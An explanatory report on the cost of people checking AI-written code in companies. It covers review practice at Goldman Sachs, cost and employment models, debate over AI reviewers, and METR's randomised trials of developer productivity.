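# Human oversight of AI-written code in companies: its cost, its effect on productivity and its effect on jobs

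## The claim, and how software teams check code

Companies now have AI systems write much of their software, and people still check, approve and repair the result. This has led to the claim that a company that buys automated coders will also need engineers to review and repair their code. The claim may reassure programmers, but it is a concern for employers, because the checking costs money and could use up the time that the AI system saved.

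Oversight labour means the hours that people spend checking, approving and repairing code that AI wrote. The claim contains four separate propositions about it:

1. Each AI-written change needs more checking than a change that a person wrote.
2. Total oversight labour in the company rises.
3. The company hires people to do this work, instead of reassigning the engineers it has.
4. The oversight cancels the productivity gain, in part or entirely.

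Total oversight labour is the checking time per change multiplied by the number of changes, so it can rise even when each change takes less time to check. For example, if reviewers need half as long for each change but the number of changes triples, the total goes up by half.

Extra hours of checking are not the same as extra jobs. If each of a company's 100 engineers spends ten hours a week checking code instead of four, the extra 600 hours equal the work of 15 full-time people. But if the engineers also write less code by hand, they can do the checking within their existing hours, and the payroll does not change. The company might instead make 15 of the 100 full-time reviewers, which creates supervisory jobs without adding people. Employment grows only if the company hires someone it would not otherwise have hired. Even then, the extra checking may not be the reason, because a company that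 can build software more cheaply may hire people to build more of it.

### From task to release

A change to a company's software usually begins as a task, such as fixing a payment page that rejects valid cards. An engineer edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the shared code that others can check before it is added. (Meta calls this a diff.) Software runs tests on the change. In code review, someone other than the author then reads it, asks questions, may send it back, and finally approves it. Many teams add automated review, where an AI system or other software does some of this reading. After approval, the team merges the PR (adds it to the shared code) and releases the new version to users. If the new version has a problem, engineers can revert (undo) the change or write another change to fix it.

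A developer reads AI-written code before submitting it, a colleague reads it again in review, and someone may have to fix it after release. A company that measures oversight only by review hours misses the developer's own reading and any later fixes.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs puts AI-written changes through the same process. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, described the rule on a Bloomberg podcast, *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* (2026). An AI system may submit a PR but may not approve one. A more senior person must read and certify the code, and the change then goes through automatic security and technology-risk checks before it reaches the systems the bank runs on. Junior developers face the same rule, because the bank does not assume that their code has fewer bugs than an AI system's.

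*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of review besides finding defects: knowledge transfer, the training of newcomers, team awareness and governance. Engineers who read each other's changes learn how the whole system fits together, so someone other than the author can repair it later. An approval also records who decided to go ahead with a change. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) says that accountability is one of the things that cannot be handed to a model, because a model cannot be on call at night.

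Osmani says review worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. A coding agent (an AI system that carries out a whole programming task and submits the result) can write code faster than the senior engineer can read it, producing a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. Its code is also harder to review. A human author can explain what a change is for and which alternatives they rejected, but most tools discard an agent's reasoning once the code exists, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code alone. This is a good reason to expect more checking per change, though it may not last. Osmani thinks that attaching a log of the agent's aims and rejected options to the pull request would remove much of the extra work.

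Agents also make it less clear who counts as the author. In public projects on GitHub, a website where teams store and review code, Agarwal and colleagues found that no one other than the developer who had set the agent to work examined 40.1% of agent-written PRs. For human-written PRs the share was 21.5%. Agents' PRs get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if he or she counts as the author.

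### Assistants and agents

How much a person checks AI-written code, and when, depends on the tool. Coding assistants came first. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggests code while a person writes. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, notes that a developer can accept or discard these short completions quickly, whereas chat tools such as ChatGPT, available since late 2022, often return entire classes or test suites that need closer inspection. With both kinds of tool, the person remains the author and does much of the checking while writing, so records of review time would not include it.

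In 2025 developers began to work alongside agents. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released that February, read and edit files and run tests while the developer watches and redirects them. Other agents work alone, such as Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024 and large companies adopted the following year. A developer gives such an agent a task and later receives a finished pull request, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code. The two ways of working overlap, since a developer can also leave Claude Code to run unattended, but checking time measured under one is a poor guide to the other.

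AI now writes a large share of the code at the companies that build the models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In June, Anthropic said the share was more than 80% of the new production code merged into its codebase, as Ghosh reported in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026). The share is probably lower elsewhere. In a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

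None of these percentages measures how much work people have left. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, far less than its share of the code (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By October, Pichai no longer considered the percentage of AI-written code relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

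### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

Practitioners were making the claim in blog posts by the middle of 2025. Garousi searched for such statements that summer and kept eight sources, seven of them from practitioners. According to one, the bottleneck "has shifted from writing code to reviewing AI-generated code". Several reported that oversight sometimes took more effort than the AI tool had saved. Eight sources can show that people held this view but not how often it was correct, and Garousi offers them only as illustration. He himself says only that net productivity falls if the extra effort of reviewing and integrating the code exceeds the time saved in generating it.

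Osmani put the claim more strongly in June 2026, writing that the hard part of engineering had moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. He cited GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, which found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but that their productivity was only about 12% higher than their own a year earlier. Osmani attributes the gap to review. However, the first figure compares AI users with other people, while the second compares them with themselves a year earlier. GitClear also acknowledges that stronger developers were more likely to use AI, so some of the gap would exist even if review took no time.

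Both writers describe a change in engineers' daily work. Garousi expects junior developers to write instructions for AI systems and do a first check of the output, while senior engineers spend more time on architecture and integration. This reassignment is behind forecasts that senior engineers will become scarce, but it doesn't directly support the idea that companies will hire people to supervise.

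Some practitioners, however, hold that human review is becoming unnecessary because AI reviewers, or the agent itself, can take it over. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, submits around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel. He writes detailed plans before they start, an automated gate checks the code before it merges, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. He still supervises the agents, but does much of that work before they write the code. Osmani advises against copying him at a company with many users, because Chen has no large team and no ten-year-old system to protect. Even at such a company, Osmani thinks the time when a human read every line is over, and he recommends sampling the output and concentrating on changes where a mistake would do serious harm.

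Argenti disputes a different part of the claim. He accepts that a bank has to invest more in approvals and automatic checks when AI writes the code, but he doubts that this slows the bank down much, if at all.

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent-written PRs in their public GitHub sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human-written PRs. Faros AI reported the opposite trend among its customers. According to Osmani's account, merges without any review rose 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. Paying customers are a different population from public projects, and Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, its result suggests that a company may check less of its code when the code arrives faster than people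 can read it, in which case oversight labour need not rise.

### Goldman Sachs and Devin

Goldman Sachs made an early and concrete version of the claim. When the bank deployed the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2024, Argenti told Fortune (2024) that the tool would add "bandwidth" and would not lead to job cuts. In July 2025 he told the broadcaster CNBC that Devin would join the bank's developers like a new employee. *Goldman Sachs doesn't have to hire a $180,000 software engineer* (Fore, 2025) reported that the bank planned to use hundreds of Devins, and perhaps eventually thousands, alongside its nearly 12,000 human engineers. The bank hoped they would increase productivity by three or four times as much as earlier AI tools had. Engineers would have to describe problems clearly, turn them into instructions and supervise the agents' work.

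Those remarks to CNBC are the primary source, and they are narrower than the claim. Argenti was giving existing engineers a new duty. Goldman had dozens of openings for software engineers at the time, but Fore did not connect them with supervising Devin, and the headline of his article suggested the opposite.

By March 2026 every developer at Goldman Sachs had access to agents, including Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. In June American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026) still described the bank as piloting an autonomous software engineering programme. The business writer Bernard Marr notes that Goldman has published no specific statistics on how Devin performs there. The nearest substitute is a late 2025 review by Cognition, Devin's maker, of its own customers. The share of Devin's pull requests that reviewers accepted without significant recoding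 rose from a third to roughly two-thirds. Cognition has an interest in presenting Devin well, but its figures still show that about one pull request in three was not accepted or needed significant recoding.

Argenti prefers to judge the tools by finished work, looking at how fast a team gets from idea to production and whether its backlog shrinks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*). In October 2026 he said that agents were turning developers into "managers of managers" and that teams now finished a three-month project in two (Constantin, 2026, *Goldman’s Marco Argenti*). If the two months include review and release, checking has not used up all the time saved. But this is an executive's summary of his own department, and it doesn't include how many hours the engineers spent supervising.

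Argenti gave much the same answer when asked about headcount in March and again in October. He said the bank might be able to employ fewer developers, but its backlog holds far more work than it funds in any year. By that reasoning, engineers keep their jobs because of the demand for software, not the need for supervisors. The bank had nearly 12,000 engineers in July 2025 and more than 12,000 developers in October 2026. These round numbers fit his answer, but they are too coarse to show whether the bank added a few hundred reviewers.

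Goldman updated its policy in October 2026 to take the advanced coding tools, Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools, away from traders and bankers. Engineers and "strats", the bank's quantitative developers, kept them, as Cornelißen reported in *Goldman Sachs: Coding-Agenten nur für Engineers* (2026). Other banks have set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). As recently as July, Argenti had praised staff outside the technology division for building their own software with AI and passing it on to the developers, who presumably then had to check it or rebuild it. Cornelißen found the bank's stated reasons for the restriction thin, and it is unclear whether that extra work was one of the real reasons.

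## The economics of pairing an automated coder with a human supervisor

A company can work out whether a coding agent saves money by comparing two ways of making the same change. The agent pays for itself when

*briefing + checking + review + (probability of repair × repair time) + tool cost + expected cost of missed faults*

comes to less than the cost of writing and reviewing the change by hand.

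Briefing is the time an engineer spends describing the task to the agent, and checking is the time the same engineer spends reading the result before review. The last term covers losses from faults that nobody catches before release, such as an outage or a wrong payment. Code written by people has faults too, so the repair and missed-fault terms should count only the faults the agent adds beyond the usual rate.

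### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, and they leave out tool costs and missed faults for the moment.

| Hours per change | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 | 0 |
| Briefing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Checking by the author | (part of writing) | 2 |
| Review by a colleague | 1 | 1.5 |
| Repair (25% chance of 3 hours) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total | 7 | 4.75 |

Total labour per change falls by 32%, even though oversight labour (checking, review and repair) rises from 1 hour to 4.25 hours. The same company could therefore correctly report that oversight had more than quadrupled and that it had saved labour overall.

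The saving of 2.25 hours is fairly robust. It would disappear if the author's checking took 4.25 hours instead of two, or if every change needed the three-hour repair instead of one in four. Reviewers are often senior, and if an hour of their time costs one and a half times as much as an hour of the author's, the saving shrinks from 32% to 27%.

The gain also has an upper limit. Even if the agent's code never needed repair, people would still spend four hours on briefing, checking and review, so the work could go at most 1.75 times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

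*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, applies nearly the same formula to professional work in general, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert tries the model once and redoes the task by hand whenever the result is not good enough, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the expert keeps asking the model until it succeeds, the work goes 1.39 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, oversight and rework made the single-try approach slower than working alone.

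The formula probably underestimates GPT-5, because it assumes that every deliverable that lost to the expert's must be completely redone. Other experts who reviewed these deliverables most often called them acceptable but weaker. But the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. Lijo recalculated the result for every possible cost of fixing a failed draft, from nothing to a full redo, and got a range of 1.12 to 3.56. Better models have appeared since, but even a perfect, instantaneous one could not exceed 3.7 in this workflow unless the experts assessed its output faster.

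### Pricing the missed faults

Timesheets do not record the faults that get through, so a company that stops checking code looks very productive until those faults come to light. To account for them, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra faults per task. The tool saves time overall only if dealing with each escaped fault takes less time than the result.

Suppose the agent's changes in the worked example let through three more faults per hundred than hand-written ones. The break-even point is then 2.25 hours divided by 0.03, or 75 hours of work per extra fault. A mistake in an internal report would rarely take up that much time, but an outage that occupies ten engineers for two days would take up about twice that. The same agent, with the same error rate, can therefore be worth using on one of a company's systems and not on another.

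### From hours saved to jobs

Suppose the company makes 100 changes a month, which take 700 hours by hand and 475 with agents. If it wants no more software, it needs about a third fewer hours from its engineers, even though review by colleagues grows from 100 hours to 150. If it uses the saved hours to make more changes, it can make 147 in the original 700 hours, but colleagues' review then takes about 220 of those hours, more than double the original 100.

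For employment to rise, the number of changes has to grow by more than 47%. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount of software people want responds to its cost. If labour per change falls to a fraction *s* of its old level and cost falls in the same proportion, total labour becomes *s*^(1−*e*) times its old level, where *e* is the elasticity. In the example *s* is 0.68, which gives the following multiples of the old levels:

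| Elasticity of demand | Changes made | Total labour | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| 1.5 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.68 |

Reviewers' hours rise in every row, including the one where the company needs 18% less labour in total, so more review work is poor evidence that AI is creating jobs for engineers.

Tool costs make employment less likely to grow, because the cost of software falls less and demand therefore grows less, while the agent still replaces just as much labour. If the agent's fees for each change equal three-quarters of an hour's pay, employment rises only when the elasticity of demand is above about 1.6.

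The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day to show that the effect on jobs depends on demand. If each worker learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators, the firm dismisses nine workers. If the lower price brings in enough new customers, it hires. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, found both outcomes in two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Automation at first increased employment in these industries because demand was highly elastic, and jobs disappeared only later, once people had about as much cloth or steel as they wanted. Bessen expects the effect of AI to depend on demand in the same way.

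Most companies do not sell their software, so their demand for it is the number of projects that management will pay for. A company with a fixed software budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it spends the same sum and gets more changes for it. It will employ more engineers only if it increases its total spending on software as software gets cheaper. Goldman Sachs's large backlog makes such an increase possible but doesn't prove it will happen, because a company funds its most valuable projects first, and the least valuable may not be worth doing even at two-thirds of the price.

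### One check for several steps

The worked example assumes a fixed amount of checking for each change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses how often a person checks. It describes a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI system can do it and a person approves the result. Consecutive AI steps can also form a "chain", in which the system passes its output straight from one step to the next and a person approves only the last result. In the paper's example, a data scientist lets an AI system fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and reads only the report.

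Letting an AI system complete a chain of steps before a human checks the result is worthwhile only when the system is reliable at every step. The average human time a chain takes is the time for one attempt (prompting and checking) divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose a chain has five steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and one check takes an hour. All five steps succeed 77% of the time, so the chain takes about 1.3 hours of human time on average, compared with about 5.3 hours if each step is checked separately. If each step succeeds only 60% of the time, the chain takes almost 13 hours and separate checks take about 8.

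The order of the steps also affects how much time delegation saves. Demirer and colleagues imagine a job of ten steps, each of which takes 5 units of time by hand, or 50 in total, and one unit to delegate. The AI system always succeeds at half the steps but succeeds at the others only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best division of work takes 30 units, because the person has to check each easy step before doing the next hard one by hand. If the easy steps come together, a single check covers all five and the job takes 26 units. This helps to explain why an agent that writes code, runs the tests and corrects its own failures can save more time than an assistant that returns every suggestion to the developer.

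Steady improvement in AI can therefore have sudden effects. In one of the paper's examples, a process has a short step that needs an expert and a long one that doesn't. At first the company gives only the long step to the AI system, and costs fall slowly as the system improves. At a certain level of quality, it becomes cheaper to automate the expert's step as well and have a single, less-skilled worker approve the final output. After that, costs fall steeply, from about 12.5 to 2. A company's experience with a weaker model may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do with a slightly better one.

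Delegation can save money even when it takes longer. If a step would take an expert five hours, but a worker who earns a fifth as much could finish it in eight by asking the AI system repeatedly until it succeeds, the company spends less by using the second worker. Less skilled workers can therefore supervise the AI system instead of senior people, provided they can recognise a correct result.

That proviso often doesn't hold for software. In the model, the person notices every failure, and checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. A code reviewer often has a harder job, because a longer chain leaves more of the agent's decisions to reconstruct. Demirer and colleagues found some support for chaining in data on real occupations. Steps that people give to AI tend to be adjacent in the workflow, and jobs whose suitable steps are scattered use AI less than their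 share of such steps would suggest. But they had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order, so the evidence depends on how accurate those orderings are.

### When one weak task spoils the product

Economists call production "O-ring" when one badly done task ruins the result. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, a product's quality equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

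If a job consists of four equal tasks (design, writing, testing and review) and an AI system takes over the writing, the engineer has a third more time for each of the other three, and the quality of each rises by a third. Multiplied together, these improvements make the product 2.37 times as valuable, so the AI system's code could be only 42% as good as the engineer's without making the product worse than before. By this reasoning, review becomes more valuable when writing is automated, and Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise as a result. They also conclude that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do overstate job losses.

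The argument depends on the company letting engineers spend the freed time doing the remaining tasks better. If it asks for more changes instead, each one may get less attention than before, and careless review lowers the value of everything else. Reviewers could also earn more without companies hiring more of them. The aleximas newsletter gives a reason to doubt that the advantage will last. A company that spends $10 million automating one of a job's twenty tasks still needs someone for the other nineteen, but spending the same sum on the last remaining task saves the whole salary. Once engineers do little except review, their employers will have a strong incentive to automate the review.

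### Why reviewers are scarce at first

A reviewer has to know what a change might break, which takes familiarity with the system as well as general skill. A company can start more agents whenever it likes, but a newly hired engineer needs time to learn the code. Suppose three engineers know a payment system well enough to approve changes to it, and together they can spend 150 hours a month on review. They could approve 150 hand-written changes at an hour each, but only 100 agent-written changes at an hour and a half each. If the team was already making 100 changes a month, agents will save the team time writing code but will not give the company more software.

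Repair requires the same knowledge. In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry hypothesizes that correcting AI-written code costs much more than correcting code the team wrote itself, because someone must study the unfamiliar code before they can look for the fault. He starts from older data showing that correcting a mistake cost about ten times as much as writing the code properly. At that ratio, if a quarter of the AI-written code is wrong, correcting it would cost two and a half times as much as writing all of it by hand. In the worked example, expected repair would then take 15 hours per change, and the agent would lose the company a great deal of money.

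This estimate is too pessimistic as a general rule. Berry's tenfold figure comes from mistakes about what the customer wanted, which tend to affect the whole design, and he says his hypothesis still needs testing. A team can also discard a bad change, as Berry advises for faulty code. If it finds the fault before release, replacing the change takes at most the seven hours needed to write it by hand. With that limit, the agent in the example saves time as long as the team discards fewer than 43% of its changes. The limit may not hold for faults found after release, because other code may by then depend on the faulty part.

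Several things could make reviewers less scarce. Engineers who write less code have time to learn neighbouring parts of the system, although they may learn more slowly by reading code than they did by writing it. Teams can also make each change easier to check. Garousi recommends giving the AI tool small, well-defined tasks, because the effort of oversight grows faster than the size of the output. A test for one payment function, for example, takes far less time to verify than the complete backend of an online shop. Better tests would also help, since they reduce how much a reviewer has to know in advance.

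Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people who can verify AI's work to remain scarce. They argue that computing power keeps making automated work cheaper to produce, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. People gain this experience by doing routine work, so a company that automates its junior engineers' tasks also stops training its future reviewers. Senior engineers also help to replace themselves when they write down what they know in a form AI systems can learn from. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice could train people faster. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how long the current supply of experienced engineers would last. It implies that a company could save money on junior engineers for years before noticing a shortage of people able to check the code.

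### Whether better models remove the need for oversight

Others regard human review as a temporary cost. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that it is already redundant for most changes. He notes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that this capacity does not grow when agents write more code. As the queue lengthens, reviewers approve changes because they look right and the tests pass, so the company pays for review but gets little assurance. He proposes that independent agents check the code and that humans approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

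Monperrus and Catalini agree that people cannot read everything agents produce, but they disagree about whether AI systems can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same faults as the AI author and so create false confidence. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using several different models, which would have to agree before a change goes through and would report when they are unsure. He offers no new experiment. Part of his evidence is that agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, to more than 70% in about two years. That improvement is in fixing problems that someone has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described.

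Lijo models how fast the need for checking would fall as the AI system improves. The reviewer keeps looking until another minute of checking would cost more than the faults it is likely to prevent. The best checking time rises linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate removes the same number of minutes. Below a certain error rate, checking is not worth doing. The table applies his formula to a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an existing fault and ten to repair it.

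| Share of AI-written changes with a fault | Minutes of checking if a missed fault costs 10 hours | Minutes of checking if a missed fault costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 23.9 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.9 |

Better models reduce the checking each change needs, and for low-stakes work they can eliminate it. Where mistakes are expensive, however, a model that makes a tenth as many errors only halves the checking per change, so a company that then makes twice as many changes needs about as much oversight labour as before. Companies also tend to give better models harder work, on which the error rate may be no lower than before. These figures assume, among other simplifications, that each change contains at most one serious fault and that the reviewer knows the error rate.

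In practice the reviewer has to estimate how often the AI system makes faults. Lijo calculates that if a missed fault takes 10 hours to deal with, a team needs to see 352 checked changes of the same kind in a row without a fault to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. If a missed fault takes 100 hours, the team needs about 3,600. Overestimating the system's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the system is ten times as reliable as it is appears to save 12 minutes per task, but the company loses 33.5 minutes once it has dealt with the extra faults. A reviewer who believes the system is one-tenth as reliable as it is wastes about seven minutes per task.

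Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model checked financial summaries drafted by another. When he told the checker that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although the true share was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts. When he told it the true share, none did. An AI reviewer, like a person, can therefore miss errors when it expects few. But the experiment also produced evidence for the objection. The drafting model made no mistakes in 140 summaries apart from the errors Lijo had planted. In a separate comparison, having its drafts checked cost 2.2 times as much as giving the whole job to a single stronger model, and the checker found nothing to correct.

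A company that expects its agents to reach that standard on routine code within a year or two has little reason to hire permanent reviewers, and can have its current engineers check the code until then. The case for hiring is stronger for systems that few people know and where a missed fault would be expensive, because these will need human checking the longest, which gives a new reviewer time to become useful.

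## Randomised trials: how long checking takes one developer

The worked example used invented times. To measure real ones, researchers can randomly choose the tasks on which developers may use AI, forbid it on the rest, and compare how long the tasks take. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, ran a well-known trial like this in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. That figure describes tools that are now nearly two years out of date, but the researchers also recorded the developers' screens, so it is possible to see how much of the time went on checking.

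### The early-2025 trial

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their own project for five years on average, and a typical project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split the larger ones into pieces of about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

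The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages the AI tasks took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The estimated effect of allowing AI is e^β − 1, which was a 19% increase in task time. The confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a 2% to a 39% increase. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but weak evidence of how much.

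Developers reported their own working times, which might have been a weakness, but on the tasks that also had screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by self-report and 25% by recording length.

### How much of the slowdown was checking

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in the recordings, about ten seconds at a time. In 44 usable recordings of AI tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more than on tasks without AI. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

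A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. If checking had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, or about 104 without the waiting as well. So checking was equivalent to a little more than half of the slowdown. The rest came from prompting, waiting and idle time, which the AI tools did not save enough writing time to offset. The calculation is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks and the 19% slowdown is itself uncertain.

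A broader definition of checking would give a higher figure. The 9% excludes testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately whether a person or the AI had written the code. Cursor users accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They would have needed an average of at least 2.3 attempts to get a usable one if they had always kept asking, but they sometimes gave up. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code himself.

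Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. After another contributor reviewed their work, developers spent an average of 15 more minutes on it if AI had been allowed and 9 if it had not. The six-minute difference is about 5% of an average two-hour task, which would be a noticeable amount of extra repair work, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

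The developers' experience helps to explain the slowdown, which appeared to be larger on the kinds of task they knew best. They also said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because of older data. This is a problem for a company that wants its most knowledgeable engineers to supervise AI. They are good at spotting what is wrong with a change, but AI has less time to save them because they could have written the change quickly themselves.

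Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed down most developers, and they thought it might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Some participants said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which may mean that some did more than the task required, though the difference could be due to chance. Practice may also matter, since the only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was faster with it, but one developer is too few to be sure.

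### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

One possible reason is that people confuse effort with time. Some participants said working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Watching an agent write tests may be less tiring than typing them, even if it takes longer.

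The gap is a reason to be cautious about any estimate based on developers' impressions, including the practitioners' reports that oversight takes more effort than AI saves. It does not show that those reports exaggerate, because the participants overestimated how much AI helped them, and the 40-point figure concerns total time, not how long they thought they had spent checking.

Self-reported gains have grown since. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would do. Someone may still have to check that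 dashboard, so extra output of little value can add to oversight labour.

METR doubted even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work available, and the researchers were confident that both had claimed too large an increase.

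### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, again letting chance decide which tasks developers could use AI on. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 the organisation had concluded that the data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained. METR (2026) published the estimates all the same:

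| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The 37-point difference between the first two rows may not reflect a real change of that size in less than a year. Six of the original developers are missing from the second row, and both follow-up intervals include zero effect from AI.

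The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

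Both kinds of refusal remove cases in which AI probably helps most. In the first trial, AI had not slowed developers down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, so they were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at estimating the overall gain. Losing those tasks could change the result a great deal. In an invented example, developers withhold a third of their work, measured by the time it would take by hand, and AI would halve the time for that third. If AI saves 4% on the rest, a trial will show a saving of 4%, although the saving across all their work is about 19%. METR has no estimate for the missing tasks, and it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected.

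Other faults came from the way people use agents. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do by hand. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the rest make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while the agent ran.

METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low. It bases the first judgement largely on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The follow-up makes it unwise to cite the 19% slowdown as a current fact, but it does not provide a number to replace it.

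### Other ways of measuring

To get round the refusals, METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. It had an AI model review 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results. Depending on the person, the estimate was about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work had actually taken. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. The early-2025 trial might have missed such gains because it largely measured work on one task at a time.

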